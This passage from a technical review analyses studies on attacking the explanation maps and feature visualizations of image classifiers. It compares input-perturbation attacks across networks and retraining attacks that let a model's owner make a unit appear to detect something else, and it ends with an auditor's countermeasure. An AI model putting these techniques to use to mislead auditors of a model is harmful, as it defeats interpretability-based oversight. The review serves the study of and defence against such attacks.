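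This is direct but limited evidence that the two goals can support each other. The networks had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and both training and testing used a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that this can make fragile networks look robust.

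## Changing an explanation by changing the input: comparisons between models

Curvature explains how a small change to an image can redirect its explanation map, but it doesn't establish whether larger networks' maps are easier to redirect in practice. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) attacked the maps of four networks in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, and their work suggests that they are.

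### Four networks under one attack

Their black-box attack uses only the network's outputs and the explanation map that each query returns for one image, roughly what a service that shows users explanations of its outputs would provide. Like Dombrowski and colleagues, who had full access to the network, they aim to make one image's map resemble another's while barely changing the image or the network's outputs.

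Vitrack Tamam and colleagues attacked 100 pairs of images in each setting, with up to 50,000 queries per pair. They used five explanation methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Every altered image kept its original label. In the table, the map error is the mean squared difference between the altered image's map and its target, so a lower value means a more successful attack.

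| Network | Data set | Map error, 10,000 queries | Map error, 50,000 queries | Output change, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

On CIFAR-100, the final map error was about 22% higher for MobileNet than for VGG16, and it was higher with every explanation method. The attack needed all 50,000 queries to reduce MobileNet's error to a level it reached within 20,000 queries on VGG16. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues suspect that VGG16 was easier to attack because it has more parameters. MobileNet has about 4 million in its standard form, while VGG16's convolutional layers alone have about 15 million.

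This guess rests on one pair of architectures, which differ in much more than size. For example, MobileNet has more layers than VGG16 and filters each channel separately before combining them. The ImageNet results also seem to contradict the guess. The ImageNet version of VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, five times as many as Inception-v3, yet the attack matched Inception-v3's maps more closely. The error for Inception-v3 after 10,000 queries was already lower than that for VGG16 after 50,000.

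Even the CIFAR-100 result is less clear than it looks. The attack doesn't minimize the map error alone but a weighted sum,

α · (map error) + β · (output change),

with α = 10⁷ and β = 10⁶ on CIFAR-100. Using the averages in the table, the sum is 8 + 41 = 49 for VGG16 and 10 + 13 = 23 for MobileNet. By the criterion that the attack actually followed, it did better against the smaller network. It brought VGG16's maps closer to their targets, but the mean squared change in VGG16's outputs was three times as large. Had the attacker been required to keep both networks' outputs equally stable, VGG16's advantage in map error might have shrunk or disappeared. The changes to the images themselves were nearly equal for all four networks, so they don't favour either side.

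### Image size and the scaling of maps

The map errors for VGG16 are about a thousand times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Most of this gap probably comes from how the maps are scaled. Dombrowski and colleagues scale every map so that its entries sum to 1. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues don't say how they scaled theirs, but they followed Dombrowski and colleagues in choosing the weights α and β, so they may have used the same scaling. With this scaling, the average entry in a map of d pixels is 1/d, so squared errors tend to shrink in proportion to 1/d². A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels and an ImageNet image usually has 50,176 when VGG16 processes it, which makes 1/d² about 2,400 times smaller for ImageNet.

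Multiplying each error by d² removes this effect. A corrected error of 1 means that the typical error is as large as the average entry of the map. Inception-v3 appears twice because the paper doesn't give its image size, which is usually 299 × 299 pixels but can also be 224 × 224.

| Network | Data set | Image size | Map error × d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 0.86 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 1.05 |
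| VGG16 | ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 2.0 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 224 × 224, if so | 1.4 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 299 × 299, if so | 4.5 |

The corrected errors are all similar in size, as expected if the maps did add up to 1. ImageNet maps now look harder to redirect than CIFAR-100 maps, not easier. That could be because the attacker had 50,000 queries for each dataset but had to work out how to change 49 times as many pixels on ImageNet.

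The correction also weakens the counterexample. If Inception-v3 received images of 299 × 299 pixels, its corrected error is more than twice that of VGG16, and the larger network is easier to attack in both pairs. If it received smaller images, the larger network is easier to attack in only one pair. The ImageNet results therefore neither support nor refute the guess about parameters.

The typical shape of the networks' maps might explain the gap on CIFAR-100. Image size can't, because both networks process images of the same size. Suppose one network spreads all the importance evenly over half of the pixels, and another spreads it over a tenth. If each map adds up to 1, the mean squared difference between two unrelated maps is nine times as large for the second network. Networks with more concentrated maps can thus have larger errors before an attack begins. Separating this effect from resistance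 to the attack would require comparing each final error with the error at the start, but the published averages begin at 10,000 queries.

It is also unclear whether a 22% difference would matter to anyone looking at the maps. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance to the target didn't always make an attack more convincing, and called for a better measure of success.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared a wider range of sizes. Besides VGG16, they attacked the gradient maps of DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, which have about 8, 12 and 60 million parameters, and reported comparable results for all four. But they used 1,500 steps for VGG16, 2,000 for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and 4,000 for AlexNet, so the similar results don't show that the networks were equally easy to attack. If the number of steps reflects difficulty, VGG16, the largest network, was the easiest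 to attack and AlexNet, the second largest, was the hardest, so there is still no trend with size.

A proper test would vary the width or depth of a single architecture and keep the data, image size and training the same. The experiment in the next section does this for attacks that retrain the model, but the comparisons in this section all involve different architectures or data.

### Stable predictions with unstable maps

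*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) compared two networks that differ even more, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. It divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes words.

Their attacker also sees only predictions and explanations, but has an easier goal. The map only has to change a lot while the image and the prediction stay nearly the same, and it doesn't have to resemble any particular target. The attack blends faint traces of another image into the original in one step. For comparison, Pesce and colleagues also added random noise.

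They measured the change in a map by adding up the absolute differences between its old and new entries and dividing by the total of the old map. The table gives results for an attack of intermediate strength, in which the other image contributes 9% to the altered pixel values. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference images.

| Map | Network | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
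|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ResNet-18 | 68% | 60% | 3.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Gradient | ViT-B/16 | 93% | 52% | 2.9 points | 0.8 points |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ResNet-18 | 63% | 60% | 3.6 points | 1.5 points |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | ViT-B/16 | 131% | 74% | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |

Noise changed the transformer's confidence in its prediction only about half as much as it changed ResNet-18's. This agrees with earlier work that Pesce and colleagues cite on the robustness of transformers. But the attack changed the transformer's maps more, so they conclude that the robustness of its predictions doesn't extend to its explanations.

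The results mostly support this, but less uniformly than the summary suggests. When the other image contributed only 3%, with the same share of features altered, the attack changed both networks' gradient maps by about the same amount (49% and 50%). With DeepLIFT SHAP, the attack changed the transformer's confidence slightly more than ResNet-18's in the setting shown here, so the transformer's predictions weren't always more stable.

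In most settings, noise changed the transformer's gradient maps less than ResNet-18's. Someone who tested explanations only with noise could therefore choose the transformer for its stable gradient maps, even though a deliberate attack changes them more than it changes ResNet-18's.

The percentages also include changes in a map's overall brightness, which don't affect the relative importance of the pixels. These changes may account for some of the transformer's larger values. The attack also uses each network's own predictions and explanations to choose the second image and the pixels to blend, so the images weren't altered in the same way for both networks.

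ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 are such different kinds of network that comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of size. The comparison is better evidence that, of a real network's labels and maps, one can be stable when the other is not, as in the two-input function of the previous section.

### The complexity of the data

How easily an attacker can redirect an explanation map may depend on the data as well as the network. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of 10. They then altered test images to make the explanation maps highlight an arbitrary square in the top left corner. The Tiny ImageNet maps seemed easier to manipulate. He and colleagues think this is probably because Tiny ImageNet has more diverse features, which give an attacker more opportunities.

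Using ResNet-18 for both data sets avoids one weakness of the earlier comparison by Ghorbani and colleagues, who had used a different network for each. Several other differences remain:

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | 100 | 500 |
| Image size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Target square | 4 × 4 | 24 × 24 |
| Accuracy of the network | 95.0% | 65.5% |

The attacker had five times as many steps on Tiny ImageNet and 49 times as many pixels to change. Either advantage could make the attack more successful, even if the diversity of the data had no effect. Most of those pixels add no detail, because He and colleagues enlarged the images from a width of 64 pixels. They also measured success by mean squared error, so the scaling problem from the previous experiments may apply here. A cleaner test would use images of the same size and give both attacks the same number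 of steps.

The same paper concludes that model complexity matters less than data complexity, but this conclusion is about faithfulness, meaning whether a map shows what the network relies on. In one test, He and colleagues trained a network to give a certain answer whenever an image contained a small white square. As the network learns this, a faithful map should increasingly highlight the square. They ran such tests on four CIFAR-10 networks with 2.3 to 23.5 million parameters and nearly equal accuracy, and the best explanation methods performed well on all of them. Attacking the maps of all four networks would have been a useful test of the guess about parameters, but they attacked only ResNet-18.

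Maps that resist attack aren't necessarily faithful. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed against two methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, and Anchor, which has a formal guarantee of stability. LIME scored 0.51 for faithfulness and Anchor 0.23, both below the 0.62 for integrated gradients, where 1 would be perfect. The attack was also weaker against these two methods because the researchers reused images they had altered to attack gradient maps, so an attack designed for LIME might have succeeded.

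### Rankings that depend on the explanation method

In the experiments of Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, the error depended more on the explanation method than on the network. On VGG16 with ImageNet, the error for guided backpropagation was about ten times as high as for the other methods, while the errors for VGG16 and Inception-v3 differed by a factor of only 1.4 before any correction. How hard each method was to redirect, relative to the others, also changed with the network. Guided backpropagation was the hardest to redirect on MobileNet and among the hardest on VGG16, but it was one of the two easiest on Inception-v3.

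A comparison of networks that uses only one explanation method may therefore not hold for another method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show this for stability across phases of training, without any attack. They adapted three networks pretrained on ImageNet to chest X-rays in two phases, first training only the last layer and then fine-tuning all the layers. They measured how much each X-ray's explanation map changed between the two phases, using 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly after both phases.

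They used two methods that highlight regions of an image by weighting the network's internal feature maps with gradients. LayerCAM weights each position separately, whereas Grad-CAM++ combines information across a whole feature map. They measured stability mainly by the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning, calculated as the area common to both divided by the total area they cover. They also calculated the correlation between the maps.

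| Network | Parameters | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 18.3 million | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 21.8 million | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 23.6 million | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by overlap under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so the change is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting call it. Stability falls as the parameter count rises under Grad-CAM++ but not under LayerCAM, so someone who had used only Grad-CAM++ could have concluded that larger networks are less stable. The networks also differ little in size, since the largest of the three has only 1.3 times as many parameters as the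 smallest.

The change in which network ranks first also depends on how they averaged the results. They gave rare diagnoses more weight so that common ones would not dominate, and tuberculosis, with 4% of the test images, received 53% of the total weight. InceptionV3 leads under LayerCAM only because of tuberculosis. Without that class, and with the relative weights of the others unchanged, DenseNet201 is narrowly ahead under LayerCAM (0.79 compared with 0.78) and well ahead under Grad-CAM++. Of the five classes, only pneumonia has a different leader under each method.

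The explanation method affects the size of the gaps between models more than their ranking. For X-rays of patients with COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's hardly changes (0.825 and 0.818).

Replacing overlap with correlation changes the ranking much more than replacing the explanation method does. ResNet50V2, the largest network and the least stable by overlap, is the most stable by correlation under both methods. Under LayerCAM, the order of all three networks reverses. Large highlighted areas may be part of the reason, because they overlap substantially even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with 0.18 if each covers 30%. A network that highlights most of the X-ray can therefore look stable by overlap even if the pattern within the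 highlighted area changes completely.

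## Changing an explanation by retraining the model: a test of size

An attacker who controls a network can retrain it until its explanations mislead, without changing the images. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of attack on 16 networks that differed mainly in size. The networks shared one basic design and were trained on the same images, and the researchers tried to make each of them show the same false picture.

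Bareeva and colleagues attacked feature visualization, which usually starts from an image of random noise and changes it step by step until it strongly excites a chosen unit. They retrained the network with two goals: the search should end at a picture they had picked, and the network should respond to ordinary images as before. The goals are compatible because noise looks nothing like ordinary images, so a network can respond differently to images near the noise than to ordinary ones.

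On ResNet-50, for example, they made the unit for wolf spiders appear to detect Dalmatians. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still distinguished wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Of the visualizations of ten other units, only the one for hammerhead sharks changed noticeably. A model's owner may therefore be able to hide what a unit does from an auditor with little loss of accuracy.

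### Sixteen sizes of one network

The 16 networks are variants of VGG, a stack of convolutional layers without skip connections. Bareeva and colleagues combined four depths with four widths. The depths follow the standard designs VGG11, VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19, which have 8, 10, 13 and 16 convolutional layers. The widths are 8, 16, 32 and 64 channels in the first layer, and the last layers have eight times as many channels as the first. All the networks classify CIFAR-10 images. In each one, the researchers attacked the unit for cats, trying to make its visualization show a particular photograph of a fish.

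They measured how far the resulting visualization was from the fish (0 would be a perfect copy) and how much accuracy the network lost. The smallest network did badly on both measures, with a distance of 0.17 and an accuracy loss of 50.84 percentage points. A network of this width was about 78% accurate before the attack, so its accuracy fell to roughly 28%, a drop that any auditor who tested it would notice. Guessing gives 10%. The deepest and widest network reached a distance of 0.02 and lost only 2.29 points.

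In this experiment, the larger network was much easier to manipulate. Width had a steadier effect than depth. Among the wide networks, the visualization was close to the fish at every depth, and extra depth mostly helped them keep their accuracy.

Depth had a less regular effect, as the narrowest networks show. The weight counts below come from the published list of layers and include only the convolutional layers.

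| Design | Channels in first layer | Convolutional weights | Distance from the fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 8 | 144,000 | 0.17 |
| VGG13 | 8 | 147,000 | 0.10 |
| VGG16 | 8 | 156,000 | 0.08 |
| VGG19 | 8 | 239,000 | 0.14 |
| VGG19 | 64 | 15.3 million | 0.02 |

From VGG11 to VGG16, the distance halves although the number of weights rises by only 8%. From VGG16 to VGG19, the number of weights rises by half and the distance gets worse. The number of weights can't explain this pattern. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that shattered gradients, the loss of similarity between a deep network's gradients at different inputs, may explain the worse result for the deepest networks. The pattern could also be due to chance, because they trained only one network of each size.

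The grid also varies width much more than depth. Going from 8 to 64 channels multiplies the number of weights by about 64, while going from VGG11 to VGG19 multiplies it by about 1.7. This difference in range may be part of the reason width looks like the more dependable influence.

### Spare capacity

The proposed explanation is that the network has to memorize the chosen picture, and a larger network has more capacity to do so without disturbing what it has already learned.

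A linear unit has no spare capacity for this attack. Its gradient is the same for every input, so the visualization always moves towards the pattern of its weights. To make it move towards a fish, the attacker would have to replace the weights with the image of the fish, which would change how the unit responds to every photograph. A network with hidden layers can have one gradient near the noise and another near the photographs, but it needs units to distinguish the two regions and to direct the search in one of them. If the network already uses all its units to classify images, using some of them for the attack reduces its accuracy.

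Even the smallest of the 16 networks has enough weights to store the fish image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and that network has nearly 50 times as many weights. But the network already uses those weights, so the attack has to add the fish without disrupting what they do.

Bareeva and colleagues describe the convolutional filters as a bottleneck. A filter learns to recognize certain patterns and discards the rest of the image, so a network with few, small filters can't easily distinguish one particular picture from all others. They expect the match to improve with the number and resolution of the filters, relative to the size of the image. An earlier attack by Geirhos and colleagues avoids the bottleneck by adding parts to the network, including one filter, as large as the whole image, that stores the picture directly. Bareeva and colleagues expect that method to produce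 better copies than their own, but an auditor can see the added parts.

If size relative to the image is what counts, a large network that takes large images may be harder to manipulate than a small network that takes small ones. The results on other networks fit this. The table gives the mean squared difference between the visualization and the chosen picture.

| Network | Data set | Image width | Difference before | Difference after |
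|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 28 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| VGG, 8 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 64 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 224 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ViT-L/32 | ImageNet | 224 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

ViT-L/32, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, is by far the largest network here. Pixel by pixel, its visualization barely moved closer to the target, a photograph of sea lions. The attack still worked in a looser sense, because by an automatic measure of meaning the new visualization resembled sea lions more than broccoli, the class the unit detects. Bareeva and colleagues think that such a network memorizes the picture in terms of concepts it already has, which would explain why the result shows the right sort of thing without being a copy. Such an image may mislead an auditor as much as an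 exact copy would.

These five networks differ in design, data and target, and the attack used different settings for each, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of image size. The grid of 16 networks is a cleaner comparison because they all take images of the same size.

### Why this is not fragility

An attacker who changes an image has to work with a finished network, so the attack's difficulty depends on how steep or curved the network's function is near that image. Retraining lets the attacker choose the function, limited only by what the architecture can compute and what training can find. A big network can therefore be easy to retrain deceptively even if its labels and explanation maps are robust to every small change to an image.

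For the same reason, the experiment doesn't support the guess by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues that VGG16's larger number of parameters made its maps easier to redirect than MobileNet's. Their attacker could not change the network, and so could not use its spare capacity.

There is a closer connection with the universal law of robustness, under which a network needs many parameters to memorize noisy labels and remain smooth. Here, a network seems to need many parameters to memorize a false picture and remain accurate. In both cases extra parameters allow a network to satisfy one more demand without giving up the others. Whether that makes the network safer depends on who does the training and what they demand. (The comparison is only an analogy, since nobody has proved a version of the law for feature visualizations.)

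### How much the grid can establish

The most serious weakness is that all 16 networks were retrained with the same balance between the two goals. For their other networks, Bareeva and colleagues first searched for a good balance, and the choice has a large effect. In a separate experiment, they varied only the balance, using the shallowest design at its greatest width and the word "fake" as the target picture. Several settings gave the same squared difference of 0.01 from the target, but the network's accuracy at those settings ranged from 72.7% to 86.4%, compared with 86.3% before the attack. At the most lopsided setting, accuracy fell to 9.5%.

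The smallest network therefore lost 50.84 points at one setting, and it might have lost less at another. A balance that suits a large network may not suit a small one, and an attacker who tuned each network separately might find a smaller gap. The gap is so large that it probably wouldn't vanish, but only a search over settings at each size could show how much would remain.

The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one family of networks, one data set, one unit, one target picture and one explanation technique. Bareeva and colleagues tried more than a dozen other target pictures, from plain colours to photographs of animals, but only on ResNet-18. The gap between small and large networks might widen if the target were harder to memorize, or close if it were easy. They also attacked ten further units of ResNet-50. Each time, the visualization moved towards the target and accuracy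 fell by about one point, so the choice of unit doesn't seem to be critical, at least in that network.

### Retraining to change explanation maps

Attackers can manipulate explanation maps by retraining the model. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on ImageNet so that their maps would mislead on images in general, even new ones. They tried four manipulations: making the maps highlight the frame of the image, hiding the parts that had mattered most, moving the center of the map, and swapping the maps for two classes, elephants and fire engines. The share of images with the correct class among the network's top five guesses fell by about 1 percentage point, and never by more than 1.6.

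They attacked two kinds of map, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM++. The table gives the percentage of test images on which the map changed enough to pass a threshold. For the swap, this percentage is the average over the two classes.

| Aim | Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
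| Hide the important parts | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Move the center | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Swap two classes | LRP | 94.8 | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Hide the important parts | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Move the center | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Swap two classes | Grad-CAM | 35.5 | 81.8 | 2.0 |

Swapping the maps worked well on VGG19, partly on ResNet50 and hardly at all on DenseNet121, at least under LRP. Heo and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends on model complexity, but they don't say which kind of complexity they mean, and the conclusion depends on it. VGG19 has about 144 million parameters, ResNet50 about 25 million and DenseNet121 about 8 million, so the networks with more parameters were easier to manipulate, which would fit the idea of spare capacity. But the networks have 19, 50 and 121 layers,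 as their names indicate, so one could equally conclude that greater depth makes manipulation harder.

The Grad-CAM results fit neither reading. ResNet50, which is in the middle by both measures, was the easiest to manipulate for three of the four aims. VGG19 was the hardest of the three to manipulate when the aim was to hide the important parts.

The designs also differ in a way that could matter more than size. Heo and colleagues attacked maps computed at the end of the convolutional part of each network. In VGG19, three fully connected layers with about 124 million weights lie between that point and the output, while ResNet50 and DenseNet121 have only an averaging step and a single layer there. Retraining might adjust VGG19's extra layers to change how the output depends on the feature maps, though nobody has tested this. Heo and colleagues also suspect that their threshold was too strict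 for DenseNet121, since some of its maps visibly shifted without passing it. The three networks differ in too many respects to isolate the effect of size, and the results neither confirm nor contradict the VGG grid.

Their explanation of why the attack works does fit the idea of spare capacity. Two boundaries can classify the same data almost equally well and still have completely different gradients, so an attacker can replace one with the other. A more flexible network should have more such pairs.

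Heo and colleagues also retrained a ResNet50 that had already undergone adversarial training, which defends against small changes to the input. That defence did not stop them from manipulating the model's explanations by changing its weights. The Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame of the image as intended, while accuracy stayed about the same on clean and attacked images.

### Checking against real images

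The attack on feature visualizations leaves the unit's response to real images nearly intact, so those images can still show what the unit detects. Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor collect the real images that activate the unit most strongly and compare them with the synthesized picture. If the picture shows a Dalmatian but the images are all of spiders, something is wrong. The auditor doesn't need the original network for this comparison.

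The attack changes the ranking of real images somewhat. In two comparisons, the overlap between the images that produced the strongest activation before and after the attack was 0.84 and 0.56, where 1 means identical sets. Because the first few images can change substantially, Bareeva and colleagues recommend looking at more of the top-ranked images, which often reveals the original concept.

An auditor needs suitable images for this check, and an owner with something to hide may not hand over the training data. If the auditor's collection contains no wolf spiders, the top-ranked images will show whatever comes closest. An attacker who expects the check could also try to alter the ranking of real images, but that would change the behaviour the attack is supposed to preserve. Spare capacity may even help the auditor, because the better a large network preserves its responses to real images,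 the more clearly those images should contradict the false picture.
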